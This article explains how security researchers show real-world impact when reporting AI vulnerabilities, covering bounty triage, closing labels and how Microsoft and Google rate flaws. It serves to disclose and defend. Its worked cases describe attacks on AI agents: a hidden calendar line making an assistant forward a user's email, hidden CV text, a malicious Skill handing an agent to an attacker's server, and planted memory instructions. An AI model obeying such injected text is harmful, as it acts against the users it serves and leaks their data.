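# How to show the real-world impact of an AI vulnerability in a bug report

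## How AI vulnerability reports are made and judged

In a vulnerability report, an outside researcher tells a company about a security flaw in one of its products. Many companies invite these reports through a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, or a vulnerability disclosure programme, which does not pay. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) studied 264 companies that make or run AI products. Of these, 40% ran a bug bounty, about 16% ran a disclosure programme, and 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

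Researchers can often show easily that a model behaved oddly, but they run into trouble when the vendor's reviewers cannot tell what harm follows and close the report. What a report must show for a vendor to act depends on how these products work and how reviewers handle reports.

### What an AI product consists of

An AI product is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. The vendor adds written instructions, usually hidden from the user, that set the model's job and limits. Many products also give the model tools to send email, run code or open web pages, and access to data such as the user's files or a company's internal documents. A model that can use tools to act for a user is called an agent.

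HackerOne is a platform that runs bug bounties for other companies. Its *AI Bug Bounty* advises vendors to list each component before they invite testing: the chat interface, the software that passes messages between the parts, the file upload processor and every downstream service the AI can reach. The damage a flaw can do depends largely on those downstream services, because a model with no tools and no private data can only produce text.

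A language model has no enforced separation between instructions and data. It receives the vendor's instructions, the user's question and the web page that the user wants summarised as one sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text, and predicts the next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. An attacker can sometimes slip a database command into a field meant for data, which is called SQL injection. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine never treats the data as a command.

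Telephone networks once had a similar problem, because they carried control signals on the same line as voices and a caller could operate the switch by whistling. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), on Schneier on Security, recounts how a new standard fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Nobody has yet found an equivalent fix for language models, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will.

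Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the user types the text. For example, a customer might tell a shop's support assistant that the refund rules no longer apply to them, and the assistant might then approve a refund. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The candidate can do this without accessing the recruiter's system. If the model also has tools, David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could do as much harm as they could with direct access to those tools.

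A jailbreak is input that a user writes to get a model to produce content its rules forbid. For example, someone might present a request for poison-making instructions as a scene in a novel. The user benefits, and usually no other customer's data or account is involved, whereas indirect injection makes the product act against the person using it. Usage of the terms varies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology classifies jailbreaking as direct prompt injection. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, on his weblog, the developer Simon Willison calls this a misclassification. A reporter can avoid that argument by stating who supplied the text and who was harmed by the result.

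### From discovery to publication

The process for handling AI flaws comes from ordinary software. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates between researchers and vendors. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists, in order, discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a hidden line in a calendar invitation makes an assistant forward the recipient's email to a stranger. The first task is to find the right place to send the report, which can be hard. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. It found that many AI researchers did not know which channels existed, and that developers often kept two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. OpenAI has one bounty for security flaws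 and, since March 2026, another for safety and abuse, and its staff may move a report from one to the other (OpenAI, 2026). The report should contain clear steps to reproduce the flaw or a proof of concept, which is a working demonstration that the flaw does what the report describes. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* ask for one or the other, and forbid including third parties' personal information.

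The report then goes to triage, the first review, in which the vendor or the platform decides whether it is valid, in scope and urgent. HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* explains that, for vendors that buy the platform's triage service, an AI system examines each new report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. The system can forward the report to human analysts, ask the researcher for more information or, if its confidence is high enough, close the report without a person having read it. An analyst who validates a report then writes a summary for the vendor with steps to reproduce the flaw and a statement of its impact, meaning what an attacker gains or a victim loses. If the researcher left out the impact, the analyst has to work it out before the report reaches the vendor's engineers.

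Vendors check reports again themselves. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the software company's handbook page for its security engineers, tells them to "trust but verify" the platform's validation and to decide whether the reported behaviour is really a feature. Microsoft first checks whether a report meets its definition of a security vulnerability. Its staff then try to reproduce the problem and, if they succeed, evaluate its severity and impact. Severity is the vendor's rating of how bad the flaw is. Many programmes calculate it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with what the attacker gains.

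A senior security engineer at the search company Elastic spends 30 to 60 minutes reviewing a typical report, while submitting one takes almost no effort. AI writing tools have widened that gap, and reviewers have become impatient with padding. Chromium is the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and its *Shepherding AI Reports* tells reviewers of AI-written submissions to skip the "fluff about impact or theory" and look for the actual bug. Generic warnings about data theft therefore do little for a report, and the calendar researcher needs to include the forwarded email as evidence.

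If the vendor accepts the report, its engineers write a fix, and the vendor may ask the researcher to confirm that it works. The vendor alone decides whether to pay and how much. HackerOne's suggested minimums for AI products range from $200 for a low-severity flaw to $5,000 for a critical one, and are higher for systems that have already been heavily tested. Publication comes last, and under HackerOne's default setting, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days of a request if neither side objects. A report closed any other way becomes public only if both sides agree, and some vendors forbid publication.

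### The closing labels and what they cost

When a vendor or analyst closes a report on HackerOne, they label it. The label changes the researcher's reputation, a running score that starts at 100. The table combines the definitions in HackerOne's *Report States* with the points in HackerOne's *Reputation*.

| Label | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The vendor has dealt with a valid flaw | +7 |
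| Informative | The information is valid but requires no action | 0 |
| Duplicate | Someone reported the flaw earlier, or the vendor already knew of it | +2, 0 or −5 |
| Not Applicable | The report has no valid, reproducible issue and does not demonstrate security implications | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate vulnerability, or is incomprehensible, abusive or promotional | −10 |

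A researcher who submits a duplicate gains two points if the vendor resolves the earlier report and that report was still private when the duplicate arrived. The researcher loses five points if the earlier report was already public or was closed as Not Applicable. Each bounty also adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average.

Reviewers can also leave a report open as Needs More Info when they cannot reproduce the flaw or cannot see its impact. If it stays in that state for more than 30 days, it closes automatically as Informative. A researcher who realises that a report will fail can withdraw it before validation without penalty.

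The scores control which programmes a researcher can report to. HackerOne also calculates Signal, the average reputation per closed report, on a scale from −10 to 7. One Resolved report outweighs one Not Applicable report but not two. Vendors can set a minimum Signal, commonly zero, and a researcher below it has three trial reports to share among all the programmes that require a higher Signal. According to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, someone who uses all three must wait 90 days, unless the platform or a vendor validates one of their reports sooner. The open-source project Node.js set its minimum at 1.0 after receiving more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January. It later stopped taking HackerOne submissions from new researchers with no Signal, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

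Informative is milder than these penalties, but it still puts the researcher at a disadvantage. Vendors often use it to mean that they accept the risk, and the researcher then usually goes unpaid and cannot publish on the platform without the vendor's consent. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* specifies that Informative reports don't count towards Signal, so someone whose AI findings all end this way builds no record. The rival platform Intigriti has a separate label for accepted risks. Its *Submission lifecycle* defines "Accepted risk" as a label for a real vulnerability that the vendor chooses not to fix, and the label improves the researcher's validity ratio.

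A researcher's reputation may also sway reviewers. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 published HackerOne reports and found 259 pairs with very similar text but different outcomes. The researcher with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. In one pair, two people reported the same web flaw with nearly the same demonstration. The report from the researcher with 8,342 reputation points was marked Resolved, and the report from the one with 44 was marked Informative. However, they reported to different companies, and the flaw may have mattered more at one than at the other. Reputation also partly reflects skill, since it comes from past success, so the evidence that it sways reviewers is only suggestive.

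### Why AI flaws fit the process badly

Reviewers of ordinary software expect the same steps to give the same result, but a language model's output varies from run to run, because products usually pick each token partly at random, and the vendor may change the model between the researcher's test and the reviewer's. HackerOne advises vendors to freeze non-critical updates during a bounty so that the system stays stable for testers. The reviewer also has to know which model to test. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, how the researcher accessed it and the location, but of these details most reporting forms cover only the model's name. Some vendors have set rules for inconsistent behaviour. For example, OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time.

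It is also hard to say which AI behavior counts as a vulnerability. HackerOne defines a vulnerability as a bug that lets an attacker act "in violation of an expressed security policy". Everyone knows the policy for a login page. TianPan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) points out that an AI feature's specification often amounts to answering helpfully, and a researcher who gets an unhelpful answer may have found something the model has always done. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw more broadly, to include violations of an "explicit or implicit policy", which covers more cases but leaves researchers and vendors to argue about what was implicit. Vendors can avoid some of these arguments by writing the policy down. HackerOne's guide suggests stating that the assistant should not access other users' data or change the current user's account. A researcher who shows the assistant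 doing either can then cite a written rule.

A reviewer can also believe a report but have no specific fix to give an engineer. A programmer can usually trace an ordinary bug to particular lines of code. When a model follows a stranger's instructions, the cause lies in what it learned from its training data, and blocking one phrase achieves little because an attacker can keep rewording it. OpenAI has given a similar reason for excluding model safety issues from its security bounty, saying they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Under its newer safety bounty, OpenAI will consider flaws outside the listed categories, but it looks for a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

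Engineers can change the ordinary software around the model. David C recommends fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do, whatever text the model produces. He cites, for example, the rule that a model processing a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. For the calendar flaw, the vendor might stop the assistant from sending mail while it handles an invitation from outside. That change would block many wordings of the attack. Later reports of new wordings are unlikely to earn much, because under HackerOne's *Severity* guidance, vendors may treat reports with the same fix as duplicates or pay much less for them.

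Researchers disagree about whether AI vulnerabilities need special disclosure rules, and Piao and colleagues describe two positions. One is that AI flaws are a new kind of flaw, because they exploit rules that a model inferred from data, and that disclosure policies should address them specifically. The other is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database or a language model. The second view is more useful to someone writing a report, because a leaked file breaks a rule that the vendor already enforces elsewhere and points to a place where an engineer could add a control. But showing a leaked file does not help if the attack worked once and the reviewer's five attempts all fail.

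## What vendors mean by impact

Since 20 October 2026, Microsoft's reviewers have marked each bounty report Complete or Not Complete, and a report that doesn't state the impact is Not Complete. Microsoft (2026) describes impact as "what an attacker could accomplish and what is affected". The reviewers judge the researcher's first submission, and an eligible report that is missing something may earn a smaller bounty. They assess severity separately, so a report can be Complete and still earn nothing.

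Because Microsoft asks what an attacker *could* accomplish, a researcher does not need a real victim. The late 2024 bounty rules for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, even prohibited accessing anyone else's data. Microsoft encouraged researchers to create test accounts and show that one account could access another's data. For the calendar attack, a researcher could send the invitation from one test account to another, then show the recipient's email arriving at the sender's address.

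### Technique, behaviour, boundary and consequence

A report on an AI flaw can describe the technique the attacker uses to influence the model, the model's resulting behaviour, the security boundary and the impact. The security boundary is a limit the vendor promises to enforce, such as preventing one user from reading another's files. The impact is the consequence for the attacker or the victim. The table compares the calendar attack with the jailbreak that asks for poison-making instructions.

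| | Calendar attack | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | A hidden line in an invitation | A forbidden request framed as fiction |
| Behaviour | The assistant obeys the line and sends an email | The model writes instructions that it should refuse to write |
| Security boundary | Strangers cannot read the user's mailbox | None crossed |
| Consequence | A stranger has the user's email | No other user loses data or control of an account |

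Many AI reports describe a model's behaviour without showing its impact. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) reviews the first year in which Google paid for reports of flaws in its generative AI products. Brown and Jaycox found that many researchers were working on out-of-scope problems, particularly jailbreaks. Google received over 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. Google's other bounties had a similar rate, so this does not show that AI reports are unusually weak. Brown and Jaycox do not say how many of the other AI reports failed for lack of impact.

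A reviewer can learn little about harm from a description of the behaviour, because the same behaviour can have very different results. An assistant that obeys a hidden instruction in an invitation might answer in rhyme, or it might forward the user's email to an attacker. A model can also write that it has run a command or sent a message when it has done neither, and Microsoft's bounty excluded cases in which Copilot "pretends to run arbitrary code". The forwarded email in the attacker's inbox is therefore much better evidence than a chat transcript in which the assistant reports sending it.

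The report also needs to name the security boundary that was crossed, because an AI product can harm someone without a security failure. A person who follows a chatbot's bad investment tip may lose money, but no attacker has gained access to anything. The software company Red Hat asks whether a flaw affects confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the system keeps working). If unexpected model behaviour affects none of these, Red Hat classifies it as a safety issue, not a vulnerability.

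### How Microsoft rates prompt injection

Microsoft's reviewers use a published severity classification for AI systems as a guideline. A prompt injection flaw is Critical if an attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any interaction from the user. It is Important if the same attack needs some interaction, such as a click. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft treats the report as a content-related issue and gives it no severity rating.

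Microsoft could classify the calendar attack in any of these ways. It would be Critical if the assistant processed new invitations automatically and forwarded the email while the user was away. It would be Important if the user first had to click a link in the invitation. Microsoft would assess it as content if the hidden line only made the assistant describe the meeting wrongly.

The classification gives "zero click" and "one or more clicks" as its examples of interaction. It is less clear how to count an ordinary request, such as asking the assistant what is on today's calendar, because the user has acted but only by using the product as intended. A researcher should therefore list every step the victim takes and state which are normal use, so the reviewer does not have to guess.

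Under Microsoft's Copilot bounty rules of late 2024, a report of the highest quality earned $30,000 for a Critical flaw, $12,000 for an Important one, and nothing for one rated Moderate or Low.

A new way of getting instructions into a model does not by itself raise Microsoft's severity rating. Microsoft has a separate entry for input perturbation, in which an attacker makes small changes to a valid input, such as an image, so that the model produces a wrong result, but that entry has the same Critical and Important ratings for the same consequences. Microsoft also considers how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw.

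Microsoft's definition puts more weight on consequences than it did when the company introduced the classification in 2023. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explained then that getting text into a prompt was a vulnerability only if the text substantially changed the model's behaviour, for example by making it perform a completely different task. The current definition requires unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". A researcher who shows only that Copilot abandoned its task does not meet this definition, but would have met the 2023 one, though perhaps not the conditions for payment.

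Microsoft has also changed its position on system prompts, the hidden instructions that a vendor gives a model. In 2023 it listed extracting them as a vulnerability whose severity depended on how sensitive the instructions were. It now says that extracting them is not a vulnerability. Researchers who work from older guides may still report a leaked system prompt as a finding in its own right. They would do better to look in the prompt for something that gives further access, such as a working password.

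Microsoft still investigates some content-related issues. It decides whether each is in scope by considering factors such as how detailed the model's response is and whether the information is already available elsewhere.

### What Google pays for

Google first covered generative AI under its bounty program for abuse. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Researchers found it hard to tell which AI problems counted, and in October 2025 Google launched a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the new program covers issues in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral to the flaw. Researchers must verify the flaw themselves and demonstrate a clear threat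 in plain language.

The programme has eight categories. The table is based on SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, with the $5,000 limits taken from Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*.

| Category | What the attack does | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
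| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Puts lasting, convincing attacker-written HTML in front of other users on a Google-branded site that lacks a "user-generated content" warning | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Makes lasting changes to a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
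| Access control bypass | Gets past access controls and takes less sensitive data | Under $5,000 |
| Unauthorised use | Turns on server-side features without authorisation | Under $5,000 |
| Denial of service | Persistently stops a service from working | Under $5,000 |

These amounts apply to flagship products, which include Google Search, the Gemini app, Gmail and Drive. In standard products, such as the coding agent Jules, the limit is $15,000 for both rogue actions and sensitive data. The limit for sensitive data drops to $10,000 in Google's other AI integrations. Bonuses for the quality and novelty of a report can bring a single payment to $30,000.

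heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* gives an example of a rogue action, in which an attacker uses a manipulated calendar entry to open a victim's smart shutters or switch the lights on and off. The technique closely resembles the one that forwards a victim's email, but Google would classify the forwarded email as data exfiltration, with a lower maximum in its flagship products. Microsoft gives equal ratings to stealing data and acting for the user. A researcher who finds that one injection can do both should therefore demonstrate both, particularly to Google, whose panel awards the highest amount that applies.

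Google excludes jailbreaks, copyright problems, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and what it calls alignment issues, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google still wants to hear about these problems, but through each product's feedback function.

Press reports differ on whether Google accepts prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine list it among the exclusions, while heise reports that Google accepts injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account. These reports are compatible because prompt injection is a technique that can have different effects. Google does not pay a researcher for showing only that Gemini followed injected text, but it may pay if the text made Gemini open someone's shutters. If a bug report opens with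 "prompt injection" and mentions the shutters near the end, a reviewer may treat it as excluded.

Google's staff have given several reasons for the exclusions. Brown and Jaycox said that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its effect on users hard to assess. Google also pays the first person to report a flaw, so it would have to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw, which is difficult. Any model may also have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, and preventing them all may be infeasible.

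Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, added that the feedback function is useful because it records details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

Only the point about the user's own session concerns impact. Injections that trigger rogue actions can be worded in just as many ways, yet Google pays for those. Engineers can restrict the tool that such an injection misuses, but a jailbreak that only produces text involves no tool. Brown and Jaycox acknowledged that jailbreaks have real negative effects and that researchers had consistently asked Google to include them. They planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and help develop ways to classify their impact.

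Google's bounty changes in 2026 mostly concerned other products. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) describes an overhaul of the rewards for Android and Chrome. In October, Google suspended product reports to its open-source bounty until 2027 because of a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Google advised researchers to "find impact" in its other programmes instead. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the Chrome bounty now has its own categories for AI features, so researchers also have to check which programme covers their product.

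### Hard cases

A jailbreak that appears only in the attacker's own session falls outside both companies' security bounties. The researcher has to show that it leaves someone else worse off for it to become a security report. Microsoft assigned higher severity when other users saw the manipulated response, or when the product used it to make decisions that affected them. The victim could also be a business. If a customer talks a shop's support assistant into an undeserved refund, everything happens in the customer's own chat, but the shop loses money if the payment goes through. The researcher should show the payment record from a test shop, because an assistant can promise a refund without being able to issue one.

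Google applies similar logic to its own services in its category for unauthorised use. An attacker who turns on a feature they have no right to use may affect only their own account, but Google loses control over who gets the feature. If the harm lies entirely in the text the model produces, as with detailed instructions for making a weapon, the report belongs in a channel for harmful content, such as OpenAI's safety bounty.

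Impact is harder to judge when code runs inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system. Many assistants are designed to run code for their users, so a report that an assistant executed the researcher's commands may describe a normal feature. The researcher has to show that the code really ran and that it reached something the sandbox should have kept from it, such as another customer's files, the vendor's internal passwords or a server on the open internet.

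*Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a case with clear impact. PromptArmor found that a malicious Skill, a kind of add-on for Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent, could connect the agent to a server run by an attacker, who could then give it orders and collect the user's emails, chats, SharePoint documents and anything else it had permission to open. The agent already had access to this data, so the impact came from the attacker receiving it. A researcher can demonstrate this without taking over the vendor's machines, and trying to take them over may break the rules. Microsoft's Copilot rules prohibited researchers from going beyond a proof of concept once they had shown that code could run on a server.

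Vendors treat a false answer as a quality or safety problem if the model simply made a mistake, even when relying on it could do serious damage, as with a wrong dose of a medicine. Microsoft's Copilot rules excluded inaccurate answers, and Google (2023) excluded incorrect output with no feasible path to harm. The researcher needs to show that an attacker can choose the false answer and deliver it to someone else. Microsoft also distinguished finding a wrong answer from deliberately changing an input so that the model consistently answers incorrectly, and required a demonstrable security impact.

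Rankiteo, a site that tracks security incidents, reports that researchers at Permiso Security found a flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-26133, in how Microsoft 365 Copilot summarises email. Attackers could manipulate the summaries to steal data or for phishing, which is tricking people into giving up passwords or other valuable information. A false sentence in a summary is dangerous because the reader may take it for the assistant's own advice when it comes from a stranger's email. A researcher could show the impact by using test accounts to follow the attack from the email to the false summary, and then to the page that collects the reader's password. If the report ended with the false summary, Microsoft could reasonably treat it as a content issue.

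Some assistants save notes about a user in memory and read them again in later conversations. An attacker who plants an instruction in those notes might see no effect until weeks later, when the user asks about something related, but the attacker has already changed information that belongs to the victim. Google recognises this in its context manipulation category, but pays at most $5,000 for it, a quarter of what it offers for a rogue action. Microsoft does not mention memory in its entry for prompt injection, so the rating will probably depend on what the planted instruction eventually does.

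The security company Varonis gave the name CoSnitch to a chain of Copilot flaws that combined malicious links with persistent changes to Copilot's memory and could leak sensitive data, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft fixed it under the identifier CVE-2026-24301. A researcher who has only planted an instruction in the assistant's memory can test its impact by starting a new conversation in the victim's test account, making an ordinary request, and recording whether the assistant then leaks data or takes an action the user did not ask for. The report also needs to show that the attacker's content created the memory, because users can often save instructions to their own assistant and a reviewer may suspect that the researcher did the same.

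## How often unclear impact is the reason for rejection

Unproven impact is the most common reason AI vendors' published policies give for excluding a flaw, but only by a slight margin. Piao and colleagues found it in eight vendors' policies. It is harder to say how often vendors reject actual reports for this reason, because the policies describe what vendors would reject but don't show how many reports they have rejected.

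About one in six reports led to a change in the first year of Google's AI bounty, but Google's figures do not show why the others failed. For ordinary software, the maintainers of an open-source project kept a more direct count, recording how many reports described a real bug with no security consequence.

### The reasons in vendors' policies

Piao and colleagues drew their vendor list from the research firm Gartner, which sorts AI products into categories for corporate buyers. They merged nine of those categories, such as code assistants and model providers, and removed duplicates, which left 264 companies. They looked for each company's reporting rules on bounty platforms, in the contact files that many websites publish for security researchers, and through search engines. They collected policies or contact details for 168 companies and found no reporting channel for the other 96.

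Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI flaws. The team split the relevant passages into 422 extracts and labelled each by topic, such as an excluded flaw or the justification for excluding it. Two researchers first labelled the same 100 extracts independently to check that they applied the labels consistently. Their agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher then labelled the rest.

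The table gives the main reasons that vendors stated for excluding AI flaws.

| Reason | Vendors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has demonstrated enough impact | 8 | Asana: "no measurable security impact" |
| The model is behaving as the vendor expects | 7 | Skyscanner: "acceptable behavior from LLM models" |
| The result is hard to reproduce | 5 | Meta: "cannot consistently be reproduced" |
| The risk is low | 4 | GitHub: "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off" |
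| The vendor cannot patch the flaw | 2 | OpenAI: "cannot be fixed directly" |

Eight vendors are only a sixth of the 48, and the difference between eight and seven is too small to mean much. A single vendor may also have given several reasons. However, "low risk" is also a judgement about impact. A vendor that calls a risk low has understood the harm and accepted it, so the researcher would have to show that the harm is larger than the vendor assumed. When a vendor sees no demonstrated impact, it may not have understood the harm, and better evidence could change its mind.

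Vendors also treat a flaw differently depending on how their policy names it. Of the 140 mentions of specific AI flaws in the policies, 32 named the flaw by the security goal it violates, such as keeping customers' data private, and vendors put 29 of these (91%) in scope. They were much less likely to accept flaws named after a technique or the text a model produces.

| Flaw as the policy names it | In scope | Out of scope |
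|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying the model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The calendar attack fits two rows of this table. A researcher could call it prompt injection, which four vendors exclude, or unauthorised access to a mailbox, which none of them excludes. The second name is safer and more informative for the reviewer, but it would not help with a jailbreak that only produces text. The counts also do not show how one vendor would treat the same flaw under two names. Vendors that list unauthorised access may be more open to AI reports in general.

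Amazon's policy explains why reports of hallucinations are so often rejected. It describes such issues as possibly a matter of "responsible AI usage", with "no clear application security impact" for the company to verify.

Some exclusions have exceptions. Piao and colleagues identified nine vendors that actively support AI reports, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. These vendors' policies contained five exceptions for flaws with demonstrable harm and four for flaws that a researcher can reproduce or support with a strong proof of concept. The travel site Priceline, for example, reviews AI flaws case by case and pays for those that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way". A researcher with good evidence should read the exceptions before giving up on an excluded category.

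The study classed 115 of the 264 vendors as silent, meaning that they accept reports but have not updated their policies to cover AI. Silent vendors may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection, even though its policy did not mention AI flaws. A researcher who reports to such a vendor can cite only the ordinary security rules, so it matters even more to name the security boundary that the attack crossed.

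Vendors that do accept AI flaws mostly offer the same rewards for them as for ordinary flaws. Of 33 bounties with public reward information for AI flaws, 20 offered the same, nine more and four less. Piao and colleagues suggest that the lower rewards may reflect lower perceived impact, or flaws that are easier to find.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly recorded AI incidents that the study linked to these vendors, but only about 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which may favour misinformation over quietly fixed security flaws. Even so, vendors' written rules are more likely to exclude reports of harmful output than other reports, however serious the harm.

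The policy data ends in August 2025, before Google launched its separate AI bounty and OpenAI opened its safety bounty. Some of the counts, particularly for harmful output, may be different now.

### The reasons in published HackerOne reports

Zheng and colleagues studied vendors' decisions on 9,942 published HackerOne reports to 316 programmes. They counted 1,400 of the reports (14%) as invalid because their outcome was Informative, Not Applicable or Spam.

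That 14% is weak evidence of how often vendors reject reports. HackerOne publishes an unresolved report only if both sides agree, and a researcher has little reason to publicise a failure. The sample also leaves out private programmes. The reports mostly concern websites and other ordinary software, and none of the ten most common flaw types in the sample is specific to AI.

Zheng and colleagues classified the reasons for rejection in the most common type of report, information disclosure (931 reports), in which a system reveals something it should not. The researchers found 12 categories of reason for an Informative label and one each for Not Applicable, Duplicate and Spam.

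Six of the 12 come down to a lack of consequence. In one, the reviewer accepts the finding but considers its impact too low to act on. In the other five, the researcher has found something harmless:

- a file path
- a version number
- user data that is not sensitive
- a file that was already public or properly protected
- a test password that opens nothing

In AI versions of these, an assistant might reveal which model it runs on, or print a password that turns out to be a placeholder from the vendor's documentation. In each case the researcher has to show what an attacker could do with the information.

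Two other categories cover intended behaviour, either in the product or in its underlying tools. The rest include bugs that reviewers could not reproduce, problems in other companies' software and reports outside the programme's scope.

Zheng and colleagues do not give the number of reports in each category, so the six categories about consequences could account for most of the rejections or very few. Information disclosure reports may also make unclear impact look like a more common reason for rejection than it is, because reviewers always have to ask whether the disclosed information was sensitive. The harm is usually more obvious when an attacker has deleted someone's files.

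Counting HackerOne's closing labels would not show how often unclear impact leads to rejection either. In one report in the sample, a researcher used a short description and a screenshot to show that a website revealed a file's full path. The issue was real, but the reviewer marked it Informative because the site was out of scope. Another reviewer might use the same label for a report with no clear impact.

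The study also tested whether AI models could identify the invalid reports. OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 28% of the invalid reports in the test set when given only the text of each report. Zheng and colleagues then gave it similar past reports, including the reasons for any rejections. This raised the share of invalid information-disclosure reports it caught from 29% to 86%. Even then, about four in ten of the reports it rejected were valid, down from seven in ten.

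Newer models may judge better, but a researcher who asks a chatbot whether a draft is convincing should be wary of a yes. The researcher would learn more by giving the model several rejected reports on the same kind of flaw and asking whether the draft shares their weaknesses.

Reputation may matter most when a report is borderline. Zheng and colleagues compared near-identical reports and found that the researcher with the higher reputation usually did better. They also trained a smaller model to predict reviewers' decisions. Among the reports that this model rejected, reviewers had accepted 59% of those from researchers with above-median reputation and 31% of those from the others.

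This looks like leniency towards established researchers, though skill may again explain part of the gap. The model also could not see videos or attachments, which may have persuaded the human reviewers. A newcomer should still assume that reviewers will not work out a consequence that the bug report leaves out.

### Real bugs with no security consequence

The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet, have counted their failed reports more closely. They started paying bounties through HackerOne in April 2019 and spent over $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments on 31 January 2026. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that more than 15% of submissions in earlier years were real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. The maintainers therefore had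 to read at least 20 reports on average to find one vulnerability, up from six or seven.

Stenberg mostly blamed "AI slop", meaning reports that an AI tool wrote and nobody checked. He also complained about people who "try too hard to twist whatever they find into something horribly bad" and then argue for it at length. Exaggerating a bug's impact can therefore lose a researcher as much goodwill as leaving it out.

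According to HackerOne's figures, the number of reports to comparable open-source bounties, such as those for Ruby and Node.js, stayed flat or fell slightly while the number to curl's rose sharply.

curl went back to HackerOne in March, and by late April slop was no longer a problem, according to Stenberg (2026) in *High-Quality Chaos*. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%, even though almost every report now involved AI. The volume kept growing, and *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg's estimate in May that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

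Many rejected reports now accurately describe harmless bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, wrote that about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 were "just a bug". That is nearly three for every confirmed vulnerability. He compared these reports with 45 findings from an AI scanning tool, of which the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. In one week that spring, the project received seven reports and confirmed one. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, noted that the reports were good but still tended to describe ordinary bugs or, in several recent cases, unclear documentation.

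The curl figures come closer than the policies or the HackerOne sample to measuring how often reports fail for lack of impact. But curl's maintainers decided that these bugs had no security consequence, whereas an AI vendor may close a report because it cannot tell whether there is one. Curl is also a single project and contains no language model. Its maintainers can trace a bug through the code to see what an attacker would gain, which is much harder to do with a model's behaviour. Unclear impact could therefore be even more common in AI reports, although the curl figures are not evidence of this.

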